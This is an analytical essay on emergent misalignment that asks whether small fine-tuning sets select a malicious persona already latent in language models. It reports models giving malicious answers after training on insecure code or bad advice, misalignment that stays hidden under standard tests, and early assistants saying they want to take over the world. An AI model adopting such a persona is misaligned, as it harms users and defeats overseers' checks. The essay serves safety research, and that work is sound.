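# Sample efficiency of fine-tuning as evidence about latent concepts in pretrained models

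## What would it mean for a few examples to reveal a concept?

A language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. During pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, the network learns to predict a very large body of books, web pages, code and conversation. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller, chosen set of examples. Post-training covers everything a developer applies after pretraining, such as training the model to follow instructions or refuse dangerous requests, and fine-tuning is one of its main methods.

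Fine-tuning is more sample-efficient when it takes fewer distinct examples to bring a behaviour to a stated level. Sometimes a small number of examples produces a large change. For instance, a model trained on a modest set of examples about one narrow subject may start answering questions on every subject as though it were a different character. Many researchers conclude that the model already had the concept of that character and that the examples only selected it. That conclusion combines several claims that need different evidence.

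### Personas, features and steering

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) sets out the usual explanation for why language models learn to simulate characters, which is that predicting text well requires it. Suppose a story mentions that Linda wants David to recommend her for a job, and that David secretly wants the same job. To predict what David does next, a model has to track what he wants. Marks and colleagues call the characters that a model can produce in this way personas, and they consider a chatbot to be one of them. The developer formats the conversation as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", the model writes the Assistant's lines, and post-training refines the Assistant's character.

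Measurement requires something more mechanical. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) define a persona as a consistent pattern of behaviour that people can describe briefly in ordinary language, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". They sample many answers from a model, have a second model judge which ones fit the description, and report the share that do. They measure this share both on the subject of the fine-tuning examples and on unrelated subjects. The rate on unrelated subjects helps show whether the model's character has changed or it has only picked up a bad habit in one area, such as medicine.

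The example here is a persona from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which describes fine-tuning GPT-4o on wrong advice in a single field. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, one version fine-tuned only on bad car maintenance advice suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning broad harmful behaviour that appears after fine-tuning on narrow bad data.

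Wang and colleagues then looked for features inside the model. Each layer of a model turns text into a long list of numbers, and a feature is a direction in the space of those numbers that tracks some recognisable property of the text. To find features, they used a sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that breaks the layer's activity down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, which they named the "toxic persona" feature, became more active after the bad fine-tuning. It also responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting a multiple of this feature as the model ran, without changing its trained parameters. Adding the feature made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned versions suppressed such answers.

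### The inference in premises

The argument from a small number of examples to a pre-existing concept goes roughly like this:

1. A small set of fine-tuning examples carries little information.
2. The behaviour that appears afterwards is complex. Specifying it from scratch would take far more information than the examples carry.
3. So most of the specification of the behaviour was already in the model before fine-tuning began.

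A latent concept is a pattern that a model has learned but does not show by default. Elicitation means bringing out such a concept, and teaching means giving the model something it lacked. The inference is that needing only a few examples is a sign of elicitation.

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on thousands of written examples of bad advice, which could themselves teach a model a good deal of malice. To address this objection, they also trained a reasoning model, o3-mini, by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score carries much less information than a written answer, yet rewarding wrong answers still produced broad misalignment. They take this result to suggest that misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because training draws on a representation the model already has.

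Premise 1 is less secure than it looks, because a few examples can contain a lot of information. An example may be one line or several pages long, and a person who picks a few hundred examples out of millions adds information by choosing them.

Most of the difficulty lies in premise 2, because broad behaviour is easy to mistake for complex behaviour. A model that learned to end every answer with the word "indeed" would do so on medicine, law and cookery alike, but nobody would infer a hidden character from that. The toxic persona is a better candidate because it shows up as bank robbery in one answer and contempt for humanity in another, linked by malice rather than by any single phrase or format. A person can convey this link with the word "malicious" only if the listener already has the concept. Without it, the answers would look like a list of unrelated facts, each needing its own examples.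 This is why learning from a few examples can suggest that a model already has a concept, provided the behaviour varies in ways that the training data did not spell out.

The premises show only that the specification was in the model that the fine-tuning started from. People usually say it came from pretraining, but that model had usually been through post-training too, so the specification need not have come from pretraining. Wang and colleagues partly addressed this by repeating the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, and found about as much misalignment. That rules out safety training as the source of the toxic persona, but not other kinds of post-training.

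### Three things "already there" can mean

Even if the inference is sound for the toxic persona, saying the persona was "already there" could mean that the model represents it, that the model gives it weight as an explanation of text, or that it is already connected to the model's behavior.

Representation is the weakest of these, since it requires only that the network's internal activity differ consistently between text from toxic speakers and other text. Evidence for it comes from examining that activity, for example by finding a feature that responds to villains' quotations in pretraining documents. This evidence doesn't show whether the model would ever talk like a villain. A network could represent a character without being able to imitate it, just as people can recognise a forged signature without being able to forge one.

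A persona's weight is how readily the model treats that persona as the source of the text in front of it. Marks and colleagues describe a view on which fine-tuning works much like Bayesian updating, the standard rule for revising probabilities given new evidence. On this view, the model implicitly holds several hypotheses about who is writing, and each training example shifts probability towards the hypotheses that make that example more likely. Someone who slips security holes into code is unlikely to be a competent and ethical assistant, so examples of insecure code shift weight towards hypotheses on which the writer is malicious. The number of examples needed then depends on the persona's initial weight and on how well the examples distinguish it from its rivals. Marks and colleagues consider the strict form of this view somewhat too strong for the evidence, but it gives the clearest reason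 to treat an example count as evidence about the pretrained model.

The weight a model places on a persona affects its predictions. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) measures the probability a model assigns to each successive token (the word fragments that models read and write) of text in some character's voice. Under an ordinary prompt, the first tokens are very improbable, but over the next several dozen the improbability falls towards its level when the prompt names the character in advance. The paper's interpretation, which it acknowledges is speculative, is that the model starts with most of its weight on the Assistant and shifts it as evidence comes in. A similar test on toxic text would provide evidence about the weight of the toxic persona. However, the test concerns reading within a single prompt, and applying its results to fine-tuning requires an extra assumption.

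The strongest claim is connection, which means that activating the concept changes the model's behaviour without the model having to learn a new link. The natural test is to steer the model before any fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues added the toxic persona feature to the original GPT-4o and got malicious answers, which showed that the feature could already affect behaviour before any fine-tuning on bad advice. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) sets up the same test in smaller open models, adding features to well-behaved models and subtracting them from misaligned ones. Steering too strongly will make any model incoherent, so both works limit the share of incoherent answers to 10%. Subtracting a feature can show that a fine-tuned model's bad behaviour depends on it, but not that this link existed before fine-tuning.

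An example count measures how much training it takes to supply whatever was missing, so it does not correspond exactly to any one of these meanings. If the toxic persona had all three properties, a handful of examples might be enough to shift the model towards it. If the model represented toxic speakers but had no connection from that representation to its own answers, a few examples might still be enough, provided the missing link was simple enough to learn quickly. A low count therefore fits both a concept that was already connected to the model's answers and one that was easy to connect. "Availability" is a useful word for what the count does measure, which is how little training it takes to make behaviour depend on a concept the model has.

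### From instruction-following to reasoning

The inference is older than the work on personas. It became prominent with the "superficial alignment hypothesis" in *LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023). According to this hypothesis, a model gains nearly all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and alignment teaches it which of the many styles and formats it has already met to use when answering people. If so, a rather small set of examples should be enough to turn a pretrained model into an assistant.

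"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tests the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. It describes fine-tuning a pretrained model of 65 billion parameters on 1,000 prompts and responses, 750 of them from community sites such as Stack Exchange and wikiHow, with no reinforcement learning. Human judges compared the model's answers with those of other systems on 300 prompts, and rated them equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases and Bard's in 58%. The model also beat Alpaca 65B, a version of the same pretrained model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Adding 30 hand-written dialogues to the training data greatly improved its ability to hold a conversation.

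Zhou and colleagues took this as strong support for the hypothesis. Their corollary, however, was that if the hypothesis is true, a small number of examples should be enough. Inferring the hypothesis from the small number is a different step, and the number supports the hypothesis only to the extent that it would have been surprising if the hypothesis were false. It is also debatable how small the number was, since the 1,000 examples came to about 750,000 tokens, on the order of half a million words, and the training went through them at least five times.

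*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extended the idea to mathematical reasoning, where most developers had assumed that fine-tuning needed tens or hundreds of thousands of examples. The paper reports fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 problems with worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The same starting model reached 50.2% after training on another set of 114,000 examples, and fell to 6.5% after training on a different set of 100,000. Ye and colleagues propose that reasoning has an "elicitation threshold", which depends on how complete the model's knowledge is and how effectively the examples show it how to use that knowledge, and much less on how hard the task is.

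Their best evidence comes from giving the same 817 examples to Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, a model of the same design and size whose pretraining included poorer mathematical data. It reached only 10.0% on the AIME. Since the examples were identical, the difference must come from the starting models. But the experiment did not control for each model's earlier post-training, so we can't attribute the whole gap to pretraining. The team also filtered the 817 examples from tens of millions of candidates, and some of the solutions came from stronger reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. Premise 1 has the same weakness, because a small count of examples doesn't reflect the selection and the stronger models' skill that went into them.

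### Performance that keeps rising

Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) found in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* that performance often keeps improving after the first few fine-tuning examples. If pretraining had already supplied everything, one might expect it to rise sharply and then stay flat. They fine-tuned models from three families on sets ranging from 100 examples up to 10,000, depending on the task, and tested them on mathematics, coding, instruction-following and multi-step reasoning. Accuracy rose as a power law in the number of examples, so multiplying the data by a given factor brought a roughly constant proportional gain, with no plateau in the range they tested. Mistakes of style and format had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, while mistakes of reasoning kept declining as the data grew.

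They also showed that a judge's preference can hide this. A Llama-3 model fine-tuned on the LIMA data solved 14.7% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 46.5% for one fine-tuned on 1,000 mathematics examples. GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the LIMA-style answers 84.4% of the time. Some of the original case for the hypothesis relied on preferences like these.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) reply in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* by restating the hypothesis in terms of the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task. They point out that, once a model performs strongly, the last stretch of improvement may need far more information than everything before it. On this view, a curve that keeps rising is compatible with the model having had most of the ability at the start. The reply works as far as it goes,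 but it requires a threshold for strong performance, and they concede that there is no principled place to set one. It also doesn't reconcile the hypothesis with the LIMA data on mathematics, where 14.7% is nowhere near the last stretch.

In Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, Nathan Lambert, a post-training researcher, argues that elicitation explains most of what post-training achieves. He still rejects the superficial alignment hypothesis, because the changes go well beyond style. He adds that it is hard to know when a skill is entirely new, and often safer to assume that the model was exposed to it in pretraining. This may be a sensible working rule for developers, but it is not evidence that a concept learned from a few examples was already in the pretrained model, because it assumes the point in dispute.

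Personas are probably a more favourable case for elicitation than mathematics, because a model can play a villain by using its existing abilities differently, without getting better at anything. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) also suggests this. It isolates the part of post-training that can be reproduced by changing only the model's final output layer, and finds that this part is enough for safety and for removing toxic language but falls short on mathematics. The rising curves of Raghavendra and colleagues are therefore evidence against treating all of post-training as elicitation, but much weaker evidence against the claim that a few examples selected an existing character.

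### What cheap selection would mean for alignment

Whether a few examples can select a concept matters for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. If they can, a small flaw in otherwise good training data could unintentionally give a model a harmful character. A few examples might also be enough to correct such a model. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code, fine-tuned it on harmless examples, and found that 200 of them fully suppressed the misalignment. Harmless data unrelated to alignment could also reverse it.

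We can't yet call this symmetrical, because the 200 examples brought back a character that OpenAI's post-training had already built up extensively. Restoring an established persona may be far easier than selecting a good one that the model has never played. It also matters which characters the model has learned about. Marks and colleagues note that fiction is full of bad role models for machines, such as the Terminator and HAL 9000, and that assistants early in post-training sometimes say they want to take over the world to make paperclips, a stock example from stories about AI. Few characters in books are comfortable with being switched off or with lacking a lasting memory, so a model may have no latent concept of such a character for a few examples to select. This is one reason Marks and colleagues want developers to write stories about such AIs and add them to the training data before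 post-training starts.

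## How many examples have persona shifts taken, and what changes the number?

Most of the available counts come from emergent misalignment, and they are larger than "a few examples" suggests. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code containing a security hole the user had not asked for. Wang and colleagues extended the work by having GPT-4o write 6,000 questions in each of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. Training on the wrong answers in any field produced broad misalignment, while training on the correct ones did not. The subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than the obviously wrong ones, such as telling people never to see a doctor.

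At a hundred words each, 6,000 examples would total 600,000 words, somewhat more than the 1,000 longer examples in the LIMA experiment. But the experimenters chose to use 6,000, and fewer might produce the same effect. Finding the minimum requires varying the number of examples.

### Diluting bad data with good

Wang and colleagues varied the proportion of bad answers while holding the total at 6,000. With subtly wrong health advice, mild misalignment appeared once a quarter of the answers (1,500) were bad. With insecure code, it appeared at three quarters (4,500). The toxic persona feature became substantially more active when only 5% of the code or health answers were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero.

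For the same model trained on insecure code, a persona shift takes 300 examples if a rise in this feature counts as a shift, and 4,500 if the model has to give malicious answers to the test questions.

The 5% mixture doesn't show that 300 bad examples alone are enough to move the feature. The other 5,700 examples showed the model answering well, and they presumably had the opposite effect. Alone, the 300 might do more, because nothing would contradict them, or less, because the training would be shorter. Wang and colleagues also warn that their thresholds are not lower bounds, since earlier work on data poisoning changed models' behaviour with much smaller fractions of bad data.

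The type of good data matters too. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful chat, whereas Wang and colleagues had mixed it with secure code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions less than 0.4% of the time in every mixture up to 90% insecure code. Making a tenth of the data chat was therefore enough to hide an effect that Wang and colleagues could see at 75% insecure code. This is probably because chat examples, unlike secure code, resemble the test questions, so they taught the model how to behave on those questions.

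The bad examples still had an effect. When Dubiński and colleagues added an instruction to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string, the misalignment rate was 22.3% for the model trained on 20% insecure code and 25.0% for the one trained on 90%. Even the model trained on 5% insecure code gave some misaligned answers under this instruction. They found a similar pattern when they trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes in which a fifth were poisonous, all the poisonous ones for fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

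When good and bad training examples are mixed, the measured threshold for a persona shift depends partly on how easily the model can tell them apart. If they look different, the model can learn to be malicious in contexts that resemble the bad examples and helpful in contexts that resemble the good ones. A test that uses only contexts like the good examples will then miss the shift.

### What counts as a shift

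Even without any mixing, the measured size of the effect depends on the questions asked. In Betley and colleagues' original work, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on one set of eight questions and 6% of the time on a set of 48 fixed in advance. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, note that the original team picked the eight afterwards because they brought out interesting behaviour. Most later studies use the eight.

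Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, compared those eight standard questions with a benchmark of 3,202 test items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery. Eight open models fine-tuned on insecure code scored an average of 0.00 on the standard questions. On the larger benchmark, discrimination rose by 0.18, on a scale where 1 is a move from the original model's rate to the worst possible rate. A researcher using only the standard questions would have concluded that 6,000 examples were too few to cause a shift.

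More sensitive measures change earlier, but they have a different problem. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, took questions unrelated to the training data and paired a misaligned answer to each with an aligned one of the same length. The margin is how much more probability the model gives to the misaligned answer than to the aligned one, and it can change while everything the model writes stays harmless. Nadaf calculated the first training step on insecure code for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, and found that it already shifted the margin towards the misaligned answers. The shift was slightly larger than with an "educational" version, in which the user asks for the same insecure code for teaching purposes. The first step also predicted how far the margin would later move on different questions, about as well at step 20 as at step 375.

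Taken alone, this would suggest that a persona shift takes almost no examples. But a first step on harmless chat shifted the margin even more than a first step on insecure code did, so most of the early movement had nothing to do with malice. After 375 steps, a judge model rated 1.8% to 5.2% of answers as misaligned in the models trained on insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% in those trained on the educational version, the reverse of the usual order. The toxic persona feature is a better early sign in this respect, because in Wang and colleagues' tests, changes in it cleanly separated models trained on bad answers from models trained on good ones.

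### Reversal in 35 steps

Undoing the shift took far less data. Wang and colleagues retrained a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code, this time using correct answers and updating its parameters after every four examples. After 35 updates on secure code, the misalignment score fell to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. After 35 updates on correct health advice, a subject unrelated to the original training, it was 0.5%. Thirty-five updates of four examples each make 140 examples, although the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another.

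One explanation for the quick recovery is that the model still had a concept of the helpful Assistant, and a little evidence was enough to select it again. Another is that the misalignment was a shallow change to an otherwise intact model, and almost any further training would have disturbed it. Both predict a quick recovery on the standard questions, but selecting the Assistant again should restore its behaviour everywhere, while a surface change might cover the earlier training without removing it.

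The evidence favours the view that retraining covers up misalignment rather than removing it. Wang and colleagues found that a model retrained on health advice still wrote insecure code more often than one retrained on secure code, and that some kinds of misbehaviour had not returned to their original level after 180 steps. Dubiński and colleagues retrained misaligned models on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 examples of helpful chat. Even after 10,000 examples, models that looked aligned on the standard questions gave misaligned answers when the prompt asked for a Python string.

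Some quick reversals may reflect a change in the length of answers rather than a change in persona. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The model recovered within 40 examples of safe advice, and then stayed aligned even when they trained it on the risky advice again. They later noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After matching the lengths, they could misalign the recovered model again, and they concluded that the apparent rapid recovery had largely disappeared. This need not explain Wang and colleagues' result, which came from another model and other data, but anyone who treats a fast reversal as evidence about personas should check for differences in answer length.

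A fast reversal is evidence about the Assistant persona, which post-training had already built up, and not about how available the malicious persona was before fine-tuning on insecure code.

### Longer training on the same examples

Schreiber and Goldstein provide the best evidence on when the shift happens during training. They fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on 5,400 examples of insecure code, and trained a matching version of each on secure code. They had the models complete 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". The secure version of DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote about ending the friendship, while the insecure version wrote about going after the person with a gun. A model counted as emergently misaligned only if its insecure version scored significantly worse than its secure one, which controls for any damage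 caused by fine-tuning on code in general.

Only two of the 12 models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, met this standard in both training runs, which used different random seeds. Three others met it in one run.

Training went through the data once, in 43 steps of 128 examples, so the step number also shows how many distinct examples the model had seen. DeepSeek-V3.1 had no significant misalignment up to step 8, or about 1,000 examples, and by then it had acquired at least 93% of its eventual skill at writing insecure code. Qwen3-235B had none until step 12 in one run and step 24 in the other, or about 1,500 and 3,000 examples, which shows that changing the random seed can double the number. These counts are close to the number of examples the shift took, but probably a little high, since a significance test can miss a small shift.

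If the malicious persona were so available that slight evidence could select it, we would expect it to appear before the narrow skill or together with it, not after. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that the misalignment is an artefact of continuing to train after the model has learned its task. Alternatively, insecure code may be only weak evidence about its author's character. A model can account for most of each example by learning to write insecure code, and only what remains unexplained favours a malicious author.

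Their results with reckless medical advice fit the second explanation better. It misaligned all 12 models, about 39% of the way through training, compared with 93% for code. Bad medical advice is plainly harmful, so each example is a stronger clue. But several of the test sentences concern safety and harm, which overlap with the medical training, so part of the early effect may just reflect the trained habit. On a separate test of truthfulness, which is further from the training subject, only 7 of the 12 models got worse.

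The learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the parameters, matters as much as the number of steps. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o on the same insecure code examples at 3% of the default rate, the gap in alignment between the insecure and secure versions fell from 2.38 points to 0.56 on a ten-point scale. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the coding task. Reporting the number of examples without the learning rate could therefore be very misleading.

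How closely a model has fitted its training examples may predict persona shifts better than the number of examples does. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared misalignment with training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. In most cases, misalignment rose roughly logarithmically as the loss fell. They also tried several learning-rate schedules, which vary the learning rate during training, looking for a model that fitted risky financial advice equally well but stayed aligned elsewhere. They found none that was meaningfully better.

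Repeated passes over the same data can act like extra evidence, because each pass adjusts the model further in the direction the examples favour, but the size of the effect varies. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave an average misalignment rate of 31.9% after one pass, 33.0% after two and 33.5% after three, so nearly all the effect came from the first. Extra passes mattered more in *BLOCK-EM* (2026), which describes a method of preventing misalignment by penalising changes in selected features during fine-tuning. The method worked over one pass, but misalignment returned when training continued over several, even though the number of distinct examples was the same.

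### Different models, different ways of training them

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets using the same recipe. The average shift across datasets and kinds of misbehaviour was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B, 0.306 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Ministral figure may be inflated, because that model also lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability, and a less capable model's mistakes can look like misconduct.

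Domingues and colleagues saw no clear relation to model size, whereas Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models shifted more, with a correlation of 0.67. The results may be compatible, since models above 200 billion parameters drove that correlation and Domingues and colleagues tested none above 70 billion.

Qwen3.8-27B did not shift, though a capable model of 2026 probably has a concept of a malicious character. Domingues and colleagues suggest that the cause was their use of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small number of added ones. Qwen3.8-27B has an unusual design, and in 48 of its 64 layers their LoRA recipe could not adapt the component that carries information between words. If they are right, the training method prevented the shift, and it could also explain a failure to shift in some other model.

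Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on the same 6,000 insecure code examples with LoRA and with full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter. With LoRA, 3.4% of the model's answers to unrelated questions were misaligned, compared with 0.3% with full fine-tuning. Training on bad medical advice led to misalignment in more than 20% of answers even with full fine-tuning.

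They explain the persona shift as a shortcut. LoRA trains few parameters, and shifting the model's whole character takes little of that capacity while making insecure code more probable. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the coding habit without changing the model's character, so it doesn't need the shortcut. If this is right, the shift under LoRA reflects both how available the persona was and how hard LoRA made it to learn anything narrower. Caution is warranted because some of their results rest on a single training run, the two methods used different learning rates, and Wang and colleagues got broad misalignment from insecure code with full fine-tuning of GPT-4o.

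The layers that training updates also matter. When Mukherjee and colleagues fine-tuned whole models, a persona's rate on the training subject and its rate on other subjects often fell on one straight line, after a standard transformation of the percentages. They then trained only three consecutive layers at a time. For the "unsafe" persona, updating early layers gave a steeper line than updating later ones for all ten pairs of training and test subjects. Two models can therefore give equally unsafe medical advice but differ in how unsafe they are on other subjects, depending on which layers were trained.

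### Documents, dialogues and variety

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* fine-tuned four open models on 5,400 examples of harmful medical, legal or security advice, all written by a language model, and produced misalignment rates of 17% to 35%. It then searched a million web documents for those that most strongly activated the features behind the misalignment, and found stories of villains, domination and harmful agency. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably misalign the models, but fine-tuning on questions and answers that a language model had made from the same material did.

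The documents activated features that can make a model malicious, but they did not connect malice to the model's own behaviour. One possible explanation is that a story about a tyrant is evidence about what stories contain, which the model has already learned, while a question followed by a tyrannical answer is evidence about how the Assistant talks. The paper does not determine whether the question-and-answer structure or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

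Zhang and colleagues trained models on human-written chemistry questions and answers from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. One dataset paired the questions with their most upvoted replies, and the other with their most downvoted. Both sets caused broad misalignment, so machine-written phrasing can't be essential. The downvoted replies caused more, as one would expect if bad answers suggest a bad character.

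The misalignment caused by the upvoted replies is harder to explain. Wang and colleagues similarly report that GPT-4o became slightly incoherent and misaligned after 5 to 10 steps of training on harmless human-written data. Perhaps training on unfamiliar human text weakens some of the good behaviour that post-training built up, without selecting a new character. A study could mistake this weakening for a persona shift if it doesn't compare its misaligned model with one trained on good answers in the same style.

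Smaller changes of form have an effect too. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rewrote the prompts in three datasets (bad medical advice, unpopular artistic tastes and insecure code) to change their format but not their content. The strength of the misalignment changed with the format, a difference that a count of examples would not show.

The variety of examples can matter more than their number. When Nadaf spread a fixed amount of bad data over four subjects instead of one, broad misalignment increased. Neither merging separately trained models nor adding equally varied harmless data accounted for the full increase. We would expect this if the model treats examples as clues about their author, because someone who gives bad advice about medicine, money and sport is more likely to be malicious than someone who is wrong only about medicine. However, the result comes from a single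 model.

### The smallest datasets

Domingues and colleagues list 49 datasets from work on emergent misalignment and related effects, ranging from 90 examples to about 33,000. Six of them contain 400 or fewer. Five of those six come from experiments on weird generalisation, in which a model draws a broad and unexpected conclusion from narrow data, and which Domingues and colleagues say may be a different phenomenon. The 90-example set, for instance, is meant to give a model the persona of Hitler. In their own experiments, they used only datasets with at least 4,000 examples, to make it less likely that a weak result reflected a shortage of data. This suggests they did not think a few dozen examples were normally enough.

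The sixth small dataset has 200 examples expressing scatological preferences, which are crude but harmless. *Position* (2026), a critique of the evidence in this field, reports that a model fine-tuned on scatological preferences gave misaligned answers 4.5% of the time. The rate was 5.9% for a model fine-tuned on unpopular artistic tastes, a dataset that Domingues and colleagues list at about 5,000 examples. If the scatological set was the 200-example one, a dataset 25 times smaller had a similar effect. The scatological set is a weak example of selection, though, because nothing in it points to malice. A small dataset is good evidence for a ready concept when its examples indicate only that concept, and it is hard to say what these examples indicate.

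The table lists the counts. For runs that made one pass through the data, the number of steps is the number of examples divided by the batch size.

| Study | Model | Examples | Steps | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Position* | – | 200 scatological, if the listed set | – | 4.5% misaligned |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 300 bad in 6,000 (code or health) | – | Persona feature rises, misalignment still zero |
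| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 1,500 bad in 6,000 (health) | – | Mild misalignment |
| Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4,500 bad in 6,000 (code) | – | Mild misalignment |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | DeepSeek-V3.1 | About 1,000 insecure code | 8 | No significant misalignment yet |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Qwen3-235B | About 1,500 or 3,000 insecure code, by run | 12 or 24 | No significant misalignment yet |
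| *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* | Four open models | 5,400 bad advice | About 340 | 17% to 35% misaligned |
| Betley and colleagues | GPT-4o | 500, 2,000 and 6,000 insecure code | – | Less misalignment with fewer examples |
| Drake and Eberstadt | Qwen2.5-32B | 6,000 insecure code | – | 3.4% with LoRA, 0.3% with full fine-tuning |
| Wang and colleagues, reversal | GPT-4o | Batches of four, secure code or good health advice | 35 | 0.1% or 0.5% misaligned |
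| Rao and colleagues, reversal | Qwen2.5-14B | 40 safe financial advice | 5 | Sharp drop, largely due to answer length |
| Dubiński and colleagues, reversal | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 10,000 helpful chat | 2,500 | Aligned on standard questions, misaligned with code cues |

Most of these rows give the outcome at a dataset size the researchers chose, rather than the size at which a particular outcome appears. One could find this size by training the same model on, say, 50, 200, 1,000 and 5,000 bad examples and testing each version in the same way. Betley and colleagues trained on 500, 2,000 and 6,000 distinct examples of insecure code and found less misalignment with fewer examples. Their results don't show what a few dozen would do. Dubiński and colleagues also varied the number of examples, from 100 to 10,000, but only for the harmless examples meant to undo the damage.

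Such an experiment must also give every dataset either the same number of passes or the same number of training steps. In batches of four, one pass through 100 examples takes 25 steps and one pass through 6,000 takes 1,500. If every dataset gets one pass, the small ones also get much less training, so a weak result could be due to too few examples or too few steps. If every dataset gets 1,500 steps, the model trains on each of the 100 examples 60 times and may memorise them. A convincing sweep would need to run both versions with several random seeds, because the seed alone moved Qwen3-235B's count from about 1,500 to 3,000.

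## What follows mathematically from a small number of examples?

By Bayes' rule, the number of examples needed to shift a model to a persona depends on the persona's initial weight in the model and on how strongly each example points to that persona. A small number can result from a high initial weight, strong evidence in each example, or some of both, so the count alone is weaker evidence about the starting model than it seems.

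### Adding evidence to prior odds

Suppose that only two concepts could account for the answers in a fine-tuning set. The target is a malicious assistant, and the rival is an ordinary helpful one. The prior odds are the target's weight in the model divided by the rival's, before any fine-tuning. By Bayes' rule, each concept's weight after the examples is proportional to its earlier weight times the probability it gives to the examples. Dividing the target's weight by the rival's cancels the constant of proportionality:

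posterior odds = prior odds × P(examples | target) ÷ P(examples | rival)

Here P(examples | target) is the probability that a malicious assistant would give exactly these answers. If the examples are independent once we know the concept, this probability is a product with one factor per example, and taking logarithms to base 2 turns the product into a sum:

log₂(posterior odds) = log₂(prior odds) + e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ

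Each e is the evidence from one example, measured in bits. It is the base-2 logarithm of the example's probability under the target divided by its probability under the rival. One bit doubles the odds of the target against the rival, and e is negative when the example is more probable under the rival.

One persona might start at odds of 1 to 1,000, about −10 bits, and gain 2 bits from each example. Another might start at 1 to 1,000,000, about −20 bits, and gain 4 bits from each example. After five examples, the first has gained 10 bits and the second 20, so both have roughly even odds.

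| Examples seen | Probability of target (1 to 1,000, 2 bits each) | Probability of target (1 to 1,000,000, 4 bits each) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.4% |
| 4 | 20% | 6% |
| 5 | 51% | 51% |
| 6 | 80% | 94% |
| 7 | 94% | 99.6% |

An experimenter who knew only that each shift took five examples could not tell that one persona had started out a thousand times less likely than the other.

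The same prior can also give very different example counts. Marks and colleagues use the updating view of fine-tuning to explain inoculation prompting, in which developers keep the insecure code in the training data but rewrite the user's request so that it asks for insecure code. Models trained this way do not become broadly misaligned. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a malicious assistant leaves a security hole in 80% of its answers and a helpful one does so in 5%. Each flawed answer is then 4 bits of evidence for the malicious assistant. If the user has asked for the hole, the malicious assistant might supply it 90% of the time and the helpful one 85%, so each flawed answer is only 0.08 bits. If the prior odds against the malicious persona are a million to one, reaching even odds would take five examples in the first case and about 240 in the second.

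### What the whole curve adds

The two personas in the table reach 50% probability after the same number of examples, but the second one's probability rises more steeply. In this simple model, the steepness gives the evidence per example. Going from 10% to 90% takes 6.3 bits, so if a persona does this in about three examples, each example provides about 2 bits. Multiplying the evidence per example by the number of examples needed to reach 50% gives the prior. A researcher who measures behaviour at many dataset sizes can therefore estimate both quantities.

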